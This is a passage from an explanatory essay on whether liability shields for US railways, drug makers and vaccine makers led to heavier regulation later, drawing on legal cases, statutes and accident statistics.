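States began setting up railway commissions in the 1840s. Aldrich writes that most of the early ones were supposed to improve safety but had little power to do so. The most influential was the Massachusetts commission, founded in 1869, whose leading member was Charles Francis Adams. Adams wrote a book about railway accidents, but his argument about prices mattered more to later regulation. He thought competition and cheap transport were incompatible on the railways because each ton costs less to move as traffic grows. His commission relied on investigation and publicity, so it does not count as heavy regulation.

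Anger over prices was also behind the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, the first federal attempt to regulate the industry. Giocoli (2015), in *When Law and Economics Was a Dangerous Subject*, explains that people were angry because railways often charged more for a short journey than for a longer one along the same line. Several companies competed for traffic between big cities, while a small town usually had only one, and railways recovered much of their enormous fixed costs from the customers who had no alternative. Arthur Hadley, an economist who later taught at Yale, argued that even the small towns gained from this pricing, since their own traffic was too light to keep a line open. Few economists accepted his argument, and hardly anyone outside the profession did.

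The act banned "unjust" discrimination but did not let the new Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) set a rate, or even suspend one while investigating it. Federal judges blocked its attempts to claim more authority. Hugo Meyer, a Chicago economist who sympathised with the railways, counted 35 rate disputes that reached federal court after a company disobeyed the commission. The companies won 32. President Theodore Roosevelt backed giving the commission power over rates, and the Hepburn Act did so in 1906.

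In a sense, courts' protection of the railways did bring on heavy federal regulation, but that protection was from a regulator, not from people whom trains had injured. Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, in which rich companies defeat the courts, is broad enough to include angry shippers. They quote James Landis, who wrote during the New Deal that the main drive for railway regulation came from recognizing that the courts' remedies were insufficient. The backlash claim is narrower because it concerns only liability shields. A merchant in a town with one railway would have had the same complaint if the companies had paid every injured worker in full.

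### Couplers and brakes

Workers' deaths did lead to a federal law. Railway workers stood between cars to join them by hand with a link and pin, and brakemen slowed trains by climbing along the roofs to turn a brake on each car. McChord (1913), a member of the ICC, reported in the address *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* that coupling accidents killed 433 railway employees and injured 11,277 in 1893.

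The U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* (1893), better known as the Safety Appliance Act, required automatic couplers and enough train brakes for the driver to control the speed without brakemen on the roof. The fine was $100 for each violation. This was heavy regulation, and it is the best evidence on the railways for the backlash claim. At $200 a death, the 433 deaths would have cost the companies $86,600, or less than seven cents for each of the 1.3 million cars and engines then in use. Injuries added to that, but a company looking only at its own costs had little reason to hurry. Congress also seems to have seen the connection between weak liability and safety. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reprints a clause in the act that removed one of the judge-made defences, so that a worker hurt by unlawful equipment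 did not assume the risk by staying in the job after learning of it.

Still, full liability might not have been enough. Railways constantly exchanged cars, so an automatic coupler was of limited use unless it fitted other companies' cars. Several states passed their own laws, but McChord thought these made things worse because different states ended up with different couplers. By 1891 even much of the industry agreed that something had to be done. Lawsuits could not have set a national standard, but the ICC, which already existed because of the dispute over freight charges, could help set one. Its first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, gave reformers data on the problem.

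By McChord's figures, coupling accidents killed 209 employees and injured 2,966 in 1911. The railways had almost twice as many cars and engines as in 1893, and deaths and injuries together had fallen by more than 85 per cent per million vehicles. The law explains only part of this fall. About a quarter of the equipment already had automatic couplers in 1893, and Aldrich notes that railways had begun to install them because they also raised productivity. McDonald's yearly figures, which cover only trainmen, show deaths falling from 310 in 1893 to 181 in 1894, long before the extended deadline of August 1900, and standing at 188 in 1900. Injuries are better evidence of the law's effect. They fell from 5,539 in 1894 to 2,377 in 1901, when the law had been fully in force for several months.

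The law did not protect the largest group of victims. Between 1890 and 1909, American railways killed 163,171 people, and more than half of them (86,733) were trespassers, mostly people walking on the tracks. Trespassers had weak claims in court and no union. If uncompensated harm were enough to produce heavy regulation, they should have been the first group to get a protective law. In 1913, McChord suggested forbidding people to walk on the tracks.

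### The same doctrines in Britain

Injured workers had much the same trouble under British law, and Fishback and Kantor describe the British negligence system as parallel to the American one. But regulation came far sooner in Britain than in the United States. Parliament created railway inspectors in 1840, and in 1842 it allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to postpone the opening of a passenger line that an inspector considered dangerous. At that time the common law gave families no claim over a death, in Britain or in much of the United States. The Fatal Accidents Act of 1846 gave British families such a claim, and railway inspection continued after it passed.

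The early British rules protected passengers, who could sue, rather than railway workers. In 1889, after a runaway excursion train at Armagh killed about 80 people, Parliament made modern signalling and continuous brakes compulsory on passenger lines. The accident drew attention to railway safety but had little to do with the fellow-servant rule.

Britain can't show what would have happened without the shield, since it had one too. It does help to show how much of the danger on American railways came from the law. Aldrich gives the following death rates, per 1,000 workers a year:

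| Workers and cause of death | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| British trainmen, coupling | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| American trainmen, all causes | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British trainmen, all causes | 3.22 | 2.21 |

With automatic couplers, American coupling deaths fell almost to the British rate, but the gap in total deaths widened. The business cycle probably explains part of the widening, because 1895 was a slump year and accidents rise when traffic is heavy. American lines also carried more freight over longer distances, with less traffic to pay for signals and good track. Aldrich blames this geography as well as the weak liability law. Both countries shared the old doctrines, so those doctrines cannot explain the difference.

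### Lawsuits return, then leave again

In 1906 Congress passed an employers' liability act for railways. The Supreme Court struck it down in January 1908 because it also covered workers who were not engaged in interstate commerce, and within months Congress passed a narrower version, the Federal Employers' Liability Act. Workers still had to prove negligence, but the new act abolished the fellow-servant rule. A worker's own carelessness reduced the damages instead of barring them, and assumption of risk was no longer a defence for a company that had broken a safety law. In the same year the Supreme Court ruled that reasonable care was no defence for a railway whose safety equipment fell short of the 1893 act.

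The change in liability was a backlash against the shield. By Aldrich's estimate, a worker's death that had cost a railway $200 now cost about $2,000. In 1907 the railways killed one employee in every 400. By 1923 the figure was about one in 1,000, and by 1931 about one in 2,000. New technology and lower staff turnover helped, as perhaps did the limits on working hours that Congress imposed in 1907. But the total death rate had barely moved during the years when Congress was regulating couplers and brakes, and Aldrich considers the change in liability far more important than most of the specific rules. This supports the step in the backlash claim where a shield weakens care. It gives less support to the step where heavy regulation follows, because the costliest reaction to the old doctrines was to let people sue.

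Outside the railways, employers soon got a different kind of protection, workers' compensation. The employer paid a fixed amount for every injury, whoever was at fault, and the worker gave up the right to sue. State legislatures had been cutting back the three defences, and juries sometimes made large awards. Employers disliked this uncertainty and paying for liability insurance when much of the money never reached the injured. Unions disliked how little workers received. New York passed the first workers' compensation law in 1910, and 44 states passed one between 1911 and 1921. Railway workers in interstate commerce kept their federal right to sue.

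Workers' compensation shields employers from injury lawsuits but requires them to pay victims. Its death benefits were worth between two and eight years' earnings, and Fishback and Kantor calculate that only about 3 per cent of the families in their Illinois and Pennsylvania samples, and at most 15.5 per cent in Minnesota, had done better under the old system. This kind of shield can also keep employers careful, so long as what they pay depends on their injury record. Large companies began to guard their machines and hire safety engineers. Small ones paid much the same insurance premium however many people they injured, and Aldrich finds that the new laws had little effect on them.

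### Rates swung back, but safety rules did not

Rate regulation is the railways' best example of a full cycle of regulation. Before 1887, companies set their own prices with little federal interference. The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the government effective control over rates, and the Staggers Act of 1980 let railways set most of their own rates again and sign private contracts with customers. The Interstate Commerce Commission kept some power to protect shippers who had no other way to move their goods.

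One swing in about a century does not establish a recurring cycle. Competition from trucks is also a simpler explanation for the return to leniency than public weariness with strict rules. Congress had regulated rates because railways were monopolies, but their share of the country's intercity freight fell from 75 per cent in 1929 to about 37 per cent by the mid-1970s. As railways lost business to trucks, the case for regulating them as monopolies weakened.

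Safety regulation, by contrast, followed a ratchet pattern, in which it expanded and was not later cut back. Between 1893 and 1920 Congress passed a series of narrow laws, each aimed at a known danger, such as tired crews, exploding boilers, and ash pans that workers had to crawl under the engine to empty. Congress then changed little for the next half-century. Derailments rose sharply in the 1960s, and in 1970 Congress gave the federal government authority over nearly every aspect of railway safety. The Staggers Act left that authority in place, which agrees with Viscusi's observation that deregulation mostly left health and safety rules alone.

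*Historical Industry and Safety Overview* attributes the growing damage from train accidents mainly to the railways' poor finances. If rate controls helped to impoverish the railways, then those controls, rather than any protection from lawsuits, were partly responsible for the strict safety rules of 1970.

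## Did drug regulation grow out of immunity for drug makers?

Medicines are among the most heavily regulated products in the United States. For the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new one, Congress has required evidence of safety since 1938 and proof of effectiveness since 1962. Each law followed a disaster. If the laws were a backlash against liability shields, drug makers should have had protection from lawsuits beforehand. No statute gave them any. The only possible early shield was a rule that judges made, and it was weakest for medicines.

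### Suing a medicine maker

In 1842 an English court ruled that a mail coach driver named Winterbottom, hurt when his coach collapsed, could not sue the man who had supplied it, because the two had no contract with each other. Lawyers call such a direct contract privity. Most people bought medicine from a shop rather than from its maker, so a strict privity rule would have protected nearly every manufacturer. In the traditional account, American courts adopted the rule, allowed a few exceptions for things like poisons, and kept it until 1916, when Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York let the owner of a defective Buick sue its manufacturer.

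The law article *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* argues that this account is wrong. It identifies 110 state cases before 1916 that mentioned the English ruling. Only 25 concerned products, and in 12 of those the injury did not happen at work. Courts rejected privity in seven of the 12, decided one mostly on other grounds, and applied privity in four, which involved things like a courthouse elevator and a building's steel supports. In every case about a mass-produced consumer product, the injured person could sue.

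Courts first relaxed the privity rule, which barred people from suing a manufacturer they had not dealt with, for medicines. In 1849 Mary Anne Thomas of Cazenovia, New York, nearly died after taking belladonna, a poison, from a jar labelled as extract of dandelion. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*, the manufacturer, Winchester, had mislabelled it and sold it to a druggist, who resold it to another. Thomas had never dealt with Winchester, but New York's highest court let her sue him. In 1889 Georgia's supreme court went further, holding the maker of a patent medicine called Blood Balm responsible to anyone it injured, since buyers had no practical way to learn what was in it. Even writers who thought privity had been the general rule accepted that medicines were different. Jaeger (1964) wrote in *Product Liability* that courts first departed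 from the rule over the sale of a drug.

That doesn't mean many injured patients sued. Appeals show which rule judges applied, not how often people went to court, and historians' samples of late nineteenth-century trial records from Boston and two California counties contain almost no suits over products. Families might also never have suspected the medicine when a sick person died. So lawsuits may have done little to restrain drug makers, but legal immunity was not the reason.

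Liability was also growing stricter, although unevenly, in the decades before the 1962 drug law. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, finds that New York's intermediate appeal courts hindered Cardozo's reform as often as they helped it. By 1964, according to Jaeger, more and more states were letting consumers sue manufacturers they had no contract with for breach of warranty, an implied promise that goods are sound. Such claims do not require proof of carelessness.

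### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

The first important federal drug law, passed in 1906, banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but did not require anybody to test a drug before selling it. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, set up a group to write a replacement. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill that June and later confessed that he hadn't read all of it, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill.

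The bill took five years to pass. Makers of proprietary medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize a suspect product in many places at once. Magazine publishers worried about their advertising, and apple growers wanted courts to be able to overturn limits on insecticide residues. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it put together an exhibit of harmful and useless products that it lacked the power to stop. The exhibit, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors", included Banbar, a weed extract that would kill a diabetic who took it instead of insulin. These harms were on display for years before Congress acted.

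The bill was not a reaction to immunity for drug makers. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that its first version would have given injured consumers a federal right to sue for damages. Witnesses told the Senate that this was unnecessary because state law already allowed such claims, and Congress left it out. Congress therefore chose to regulate after hearing that consumers could already sue, which is nearly the reverse of the backlash claim.

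In the autumn of 1937, people began to die after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a valuable new antibacterial drug. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that it killed 71 adults and 34 children, who had taken it for complaints ranging from gonorrhoea to a sore throat. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Cavers thought animal tests or a look at the published literature would have revealed the danger. The FDA recovered almost all of the 240 gallons the company had distributed, but its only legal ground for acting was that an "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

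The victims' families sued, and by October 1938 they had collected more than $150,000 from Massengill, according to a *Time* magazine report quoted in WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. That was about nine times the company's $16,800 federal fine for mislabelling. But the prospect of being sued had not persuaded Massengill to run any safety tests. A legal duty to test would have caught the poison, and Congress adopted one.

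Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin use this law as their case study in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). They observe that scholars now routinely say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In the usual account, a focusing event leads to a public outcry, and politicians respond. This account rivals capture theory, in which industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

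The role of public outcry in passing the 1938 act is doubtful. The FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* says that an outcry drove the bill through Congress, but Cavers, who wrote within months of its passage, thought the public knew almost nothing about the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, and that was because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the president signed the act, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it.

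Cavers also thought some new law had been likely all along. The Senate had passed a version in March 1937, before anyone took the elixir. The deaths changed what the law contained. None of the earlier bills required approval before sale, and Cavers thought the disaster would quite possibly have happened even if one of them had been in force. Tugwell's group had been told to keep the FDA as an agency that caught offenders after the event, and Cavers believed a licensing system could not have got through Congress. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had found them not unsafe, and the Senate passed it without debate. Congress wrote a similar clause from a House bill into the main act.

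Under that clause a company had to submit its safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods, samples and proposed labels. The company could start selling the drug if the government did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180. This counts as heavy regulation, though a mild form. The tragedy probably would not have led to this regulation without officials who were ready to use it. The Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later book on the FDA, says Carpenter documents how the agency's staff exploited opportunities to expand their influence.

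### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug companies' prices and advertising. According to Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, one complaint was that companies patented minor variations on existing drugs and sold them at high prices by making exaggerated claims to doctors. Doctors were too easily convinced, partly because they weren't paying for the drugs. Kefauver wanted the government to check the claims before a drug went on sale.

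The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that Congress would have agreed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe and Australia. The FDA had used its existing powers to keep the drug off the American market, but the manufacturer had given it to some American doctors for experimental use, which the law barely controlled. Since most of the injuries happened abroad, American liability rules can't have had much to do with them.

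Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments unanimously. They abolished the time limit on the FDA's decisions, required companies to prove that a new drug was safe and effective, and let the agency change or stop human trials. Giving the FDA control over trials was a sensible response to thalidomide, but the effectiveness requirement came from Kefauver's hearings and had little to do with birth defects. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson's complaint that the law would have done "little or nothing to prevent the first tragedy". Thalidomide helped pass an idea that Congress was already considering, unlike the 1938 disaster, which had given Congress a new idea.

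The industry also got no liability shield in return. The 1962 law overrode state law only where there was a "direct and positive conflict", and patients went on suing drug makers.

### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman tried to measure how much the law reduced innovation. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962, in which the number of new drugs depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop of 25 a year to the law. A comparison with Britain gives his conclusion some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960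 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

He then estimated what patients lost because of the missing drugs, and subtracted what they saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases.

The study was poorly received. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published a comment on it, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), in the same journal, and a 1977 essay from the Cato Institute describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave to attempts to weigh the costs of drug regulation. The study does have some weaknesses. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and Peltzman's claim that it would have recovered rests on an equation fitted to 15 years of data. The paper also leaves out any effect on safety, so it can't show whether the law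 was worthwhile overall. It mostly judges a drug's value by what doctors prescribed, although Kefauver's complaint was that advertising misled them. But when Peltzman repeated the calculation with experts' ratings of the drugs, he still found a substantial loss.

Even if he overstated the cost by half, the 1962 law heavily regulated an industry that injured customers could sue. Anyone making the backlash claim would need to explain why the rules would have been lighter if drug makers had been less protected, when they seem to have had little protection to begin with.

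### Protection arrives after regulation

Drug makers did eventually get liability shields. In the mid-1960s the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, proposed strict liability for defective products but made an exception for drugs that were as safe as current knowledge allowed. Most states adopted some form of the exception, leaving drug makers liable mainly for negligence.

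The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 required FDA approval for the riskiest medical devices, such as heart valves, and barred states from adding requirements of their own. Since the rules and the protection came in one statute, this might look like a bargain. But the clause did not mention lawsuits, and it became a strong shield only in 2008, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that it blocked many claims over approved devices. The Court reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device has hurt and never the patients it has helped. People could still sue a company for breaking the federal rules. (Congress had separately protected suppliers of implant materials in 1998.)

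The ruling led to a backlash against the shield, but the bills in Congress to undo the ruling did not become law. Crowell & Moring's *In Wake of Wyeth Pharma Decision, Congressional Democrats Introduce Bills* reports that the House bill had 65 co-sponsors and the Senate version, introduced by Edward Kennedy, had 17.

Congress never wrote a clause for drugs like the one for devices (Congressional Research Service, 2013). Companies therefore had to persuade the courts that state lawsuits conflicted with federal law. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, in a way that let it enter an artery. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million because the label did not warn clearly enough against that method. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label. In 2006 the FDA had reversed its long-held view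 and announced that its approval overrode conflicting state law.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three in 2009. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission, and at least 20 earlier patients had suffered amputations after Phenergan injections. The majority also thought that the FDA, which had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, needed lawsuits to uncover hazards. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court ruled the other way for generic drugs, because their makers must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it on their own. Whether a patient can sue over a poor warning may now depend on whether they received the brand-name or the generic drug.

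Congress did give the FDA power to order changes to drug labels, but that was in 2007, before any of these rulings. Drug and device makers won their main protections by pointing to regulation that already existed, so the regulation helped to produce the liability shield.

### Michigan's experiment

Michigan went further than any other state. A 1995 law gave drug makers and sellers immunity from product liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug and the label complied with the approval. The law excluded companies that had bribed FDA officials or deliberately withheld information that would have led the agency to reject the drug. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), supporters had argued that lawsuits took money from research, discouraged newer and safer drugs, and raised insurance premiums.

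Michigan's immunity law did stop lawsuits. Men who said that Risperdal, an antipsychotic, had made them grow breasts shared in a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but courts dismissed the claims of men from Michigan. The drug, the company and the alleged injury were the same, so this is unusually clear evidence that the law denied people compensation. Michigan's attorney general sued Merck for $20 million over the state's spending on Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and lost in 2011. In 2020 courts used the immunity to dismiss opioid claims by the state and Monroe County.

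There is no comparable evidence that drugs became more dangerous or cheaper in Michigan. Neither effect was likely to show up in one state. Companies sell the same pills with the same labels across the country, and Michigan has only about 3 per cent of the American population, so the immunity removed only a small part of a manufacturer's expected liability costs. Michigan also could not respond with heavy regulation of its own, because the FDA approves drugs for the whole country.

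Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the repeal of Michigan's immunity for drug makers in December 2023. The Michigan Governor's Office's *Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (2023) presents Michigan as the last state to abandon such a shield, although it was the only one that had given drug makers a blanket defence. Committees had heard testimony about patients whose claims had failed because of the immunity. This is the kind of link between a shield and a later law that the backlash claim needs, but the later law repealed the shield rather than adding regulation.

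Drug makers kept some protection after the repeal. Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* notes that the state still presumes a company is not liable unless the plaintiff proves otherwise, and still caps damages for pain and suffering. Dana Nessel, the attorney general who had lost the opioid case, said in the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Celebrates Bill Signing for Drug Immunity Repeal* (2023) that the bill "was never about opening the floodgates of litigation". The legislature's analysts expected about 250 product liability cases of all kinds a year, and thought a handful might concern drugs. The repeal took effect on 13 February 2024 and does not revive old claims, so the Risperdal, Vioxx and opioid cases stayed dismissed. Drug cases often take years, so 2025 and 2026 were too early to judge the repeal's effect on verdicts, prices or safety.

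Of the five steps in the backlash claim, the drug record supports only part of the first, that victims went unpaid, and that evidence comes from one state. Anger and legislation followed there, but the legislation restored ordinary lawsuits. The two laws that made drug regulation heavy can't have been a reaction to a liability shield, because drug makers had none at the time. There is also little sign that regulation later eased. Later rulings made it harder to sue the makers of generic drugs and approved devices, but companies must still prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

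## What followed when vaccine makers were protected from lawsuits?

In 1986, Congress gave American vaccine makers a liability shield that it never gave the makers of other medicines. It had already begun requiring a federal licence to sell vaccines across state lines in 1902, after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis. Neither those original rules nor the next big tightening, which followed an accident in 1955, can have been a reaction to the shield.

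### The Cutter accident

On 12 April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. According to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*, reports of polio linked to the vaccine were circulating by 25 April. Two days later Cutter Laboratories of California, one of six approved makers, recalled its doses. Roos explains that clumped proteins in the vaccine had kept the formaldehyde from killing all the virus. The surgeon general halted all polio vaccination on 8 May.

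More than 200,000 children had received the defective vaccine. *The Cutter Incident* reports 40,000 cases of polio, most of them mild, with 200 children paralysed and 10 dead. DocsTeach counts about 164 people paralysed, and Roos gives 11 deaths. Some victims had not been injected but caught the virus from vaccinated children in their families.

The government replaced the small laboratory that had supervised vaccines with a larger division, and demanded better tests for live virus. According to *The Cutter Incident*, the accident led to the first effective federal regulation of vaccines. No liability shield was in force, and the victims sued. In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories*, a California jury found that the company had broken the implied promise that its vaccine was sound, though it had not been negligent. The jury awarded $147,300 to the families of two children. An appeals court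 upheld the verdict in 1960, although neither family had bought anything directly from Cutter.

The 1955 Cutter incident brought vaccine makers under closer supervision and stricter liability within about five years. If Cutter had been protected from lawsuits, the episode would look like a textbook backlash against a liability shield.

### The government takes over the swine flu claims

In 1976 insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine, so Congress required people injured by it to claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The government could then recover the money from any company that had been negligent. More than 40 million people were vaccinated between October and December. Doctors then noticed about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme.

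About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid out roughly $90 million. In 1978 it agreed that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome did not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Under this shield, taxpayers compensated the injured instead of the manufacturers doing so. The shield did not lead to heavy new regulation of the manufacturers.

### The bargain of 1986

The permanent shield grew out of a dispute over the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine. Parents blamed the version then in use for seizures and brain damage, though later research gave little support to the claim of lasting brain damage. According to the Supreme Court, nine product liability suits were filed over the combined vaccine that included the pertussis vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s there were more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle,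 estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

Congress feared a vaccine shortage. Families were also unhappy because most of those who sued lost, the law professor Dorit Reiss writes in *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, a commentary published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A group of parents who blamed the vaccine for their children's injuries helped negotiate the new law, so some of the people with the most reason to resent a liability shield had helped design the compensation scheme that came with it.

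Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, an injured person files a petition against the health secretary instead of suing the company. A special master, a kind of judge attached to the US Court of Federal Claims, decides the case. The injured person does not have to prove fault. The Vaccine Injury Table lists the vaccines covered, the injuries associated with each and the period in which symptoms must begin. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus injection, for example, the law presumes the injection caused it. PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List* notes that claimants must prove causation for injuries outside the table.

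The money for compensation comes from a tax of $0.75 on each dose. The tax also pays the claimant's lawyers, even if the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*. Congress capped payments for death, and for pain and suffering, at $250,000 each, and has not raised either cap since.

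A person seeking more than $1,000 must go through the programme first, but can then reject its decision and sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer isn't liable for unavoidable side effects if the vaccine was properly made and came with proper warnings. Warning the doctor is enough. That leaves claims over contaminated batches, poor warnings and concealed information.

Congress paired the shield with safety duties in the same statute, as a bargain. Doctors must record the vaccine batch they use and report certain reactions. Companies must keep records of their safety tests, and anyone who falsifies them can go to prison. The government gained the power to order a recall, with large daily fines for companies that disobey. Most of this is light regulation, although the recall power comes close to heavy regulation.

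From 1988 to 2024 the programme paid about $5.5 billion to nearly 13,000 families, according to George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026). About half of all petitions led to a payment. Many of the payments are settlements, so a payment doesn't always mean that the vaccine caused the injury. HRSA, the agency that runs the programme, counts settlements separately from claims the government conceded in its *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026).

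### Did the companies become careless?

The tax gives companies no reason to make safer vaccines because, unlike large employers' workers' compensation costs, it doesn't rise with injuries. A vaccine that badly harms ten people in a million is taxed the same 75 cents as one that badly harms one in a million. Any pressure to improve safety has to come from the FDA, the remaining lawsuits or the company's reputation.

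Even so, there is little sign that safety declined. In the 1990s American doctors switched to a pertussis vaccine with milder side effects. Reports to the system that grew out of the 1986 Act also quickly revealed a dangerous product. RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, went on sale in 1998, and doctors began reporting bowel obstructions in vaccinated babies. The government suspended its recommendation in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. This is only modest evidence that the shield did no harm, since the threat of lawsuits might have produced even better vaccines.

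In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about the effects of protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a pertussis vaccination in 1992. Her parents petitioned the federal vaccine injury compensation programme in 1995, a month after the government had removed her condition from the table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines. They lost, though the programme paid their lawyers $126,800. They then sued the manufacturer, claiming that it should have sold a safer design.

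The Court ruled six to two that the 1986 Act blocks all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, thought that Congress had left design to the FDA and the compensation programme. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that nobody would make sure companies kept their designs up to date with science. In Shavell's theory, regulation ought to fill that gap. Congress did not fill it, and in 2016 it instead extended the programme to vaccines recommended for pregnant women.

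### A much thinner bargain for Covid-19

The PREP Act of 2005 protects the makers of vaccines and treatments that the government relies on in a health emergency from lawsuits. It gave injured people much less than the 1986 Act did. Grey recounts that three Democratic senators called it "a Christmas present to the drug industry" because it offered no real compensation programme. The health secretary applied the act to Covid-19 in March 2020.

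| | 1986 Act | PREP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A special master, with appeals to judges | Officials in the health department |
| Time to file after an injury | Three years | One year |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimant's lawyers | The programme pays | The claimant pays |
| Suing the maker | Afterwards, on limited grounds | Only for wilful misconduct |
| Share of decided claims that led to payment | About half | Fewer than 1 in 100 for Covid-19 vaccines |

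The last figure for the PREP Act comes from *Congress Gave Big Pharma Immunity. Vaccine Victims Got the Bill* (Malone, 2026). Robert Malone, a physician whom Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, appointed to the government's vaccine advisory committee in 2025, campaigns against the shield. Some defenders of vaccines also criticise the scheme. Reiss, who supports the 1986 bargain, wants Covid-19 claims moved into the older programme, which would require Congress to tax the vaccines, among other steps.

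Covid-19 vaccines are the better test of the backlash claim. They were new products, the shield covered them from their first day of use, and most people who said the vaccines had hurt them received no compensation. Opposition to vaccines did grow after 2020, and some rules for them became stricter.

### The backlash of 2025 and 2026

Kennedy had spent years campaigning against vaccine makers before becoming health secretary in 2025. That May, his department said that all new vaccines would need placebo-controlled trials, and the FDA said it would expect randomised trials before approving Covid-19 boosters for most healthy people under 65. Both are heavy regulation and may be connected to the shield. *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children*, from the health policy research group KFF, reports that the White House and the health department were examining liability protections alongside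 vaccine testing. The Vaccine Safety Research Foundation's *Repeal the 1986 Vaccine Injury Law* (2026), a campaign group's petition to Congress, argues that immunity removes a basic reason for rigorous safety testing.

Still, this is weak support for the claim, because the 1986 shield was nearly 40 years old and the officials who tightened the rules had doubts about vaccines that went well beyond liability. Most of what the administration did next was meant to reduce vaccination. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11. A federal judge blocked the change in March because the agency had bypassed its advisory committee, and the government appealed.

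In August, President Trump signed an order that called for similar cuts and told the government to split the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three vaccines. If officials could enforce the split, it would be a binding rule on how companies design a product. But *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that executive orders aren't laws, and that legal scholars and doctors doubted this one would change which vaccines children can get.

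The January cut could also have opened a way around the shield. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains how. The health secretary must add a vaccine to the injury table once the CDC recommends it for "routine administration" to children. If the CDC stopped recommending the flu vaccine routinely, Kennedy might argue that it no longer belonged on the table. If he removed it, people could sue its makers directly, and the makers would still owe the excise tax until Congress repealed it. It is unclear whether he has this power, because the statute doesn't mention removing vaccines and no court has ruled on what "routine" means. The meningococcal B vaccine is on the table even though the CDC recommends it only after a family has discussed it with a doctor.

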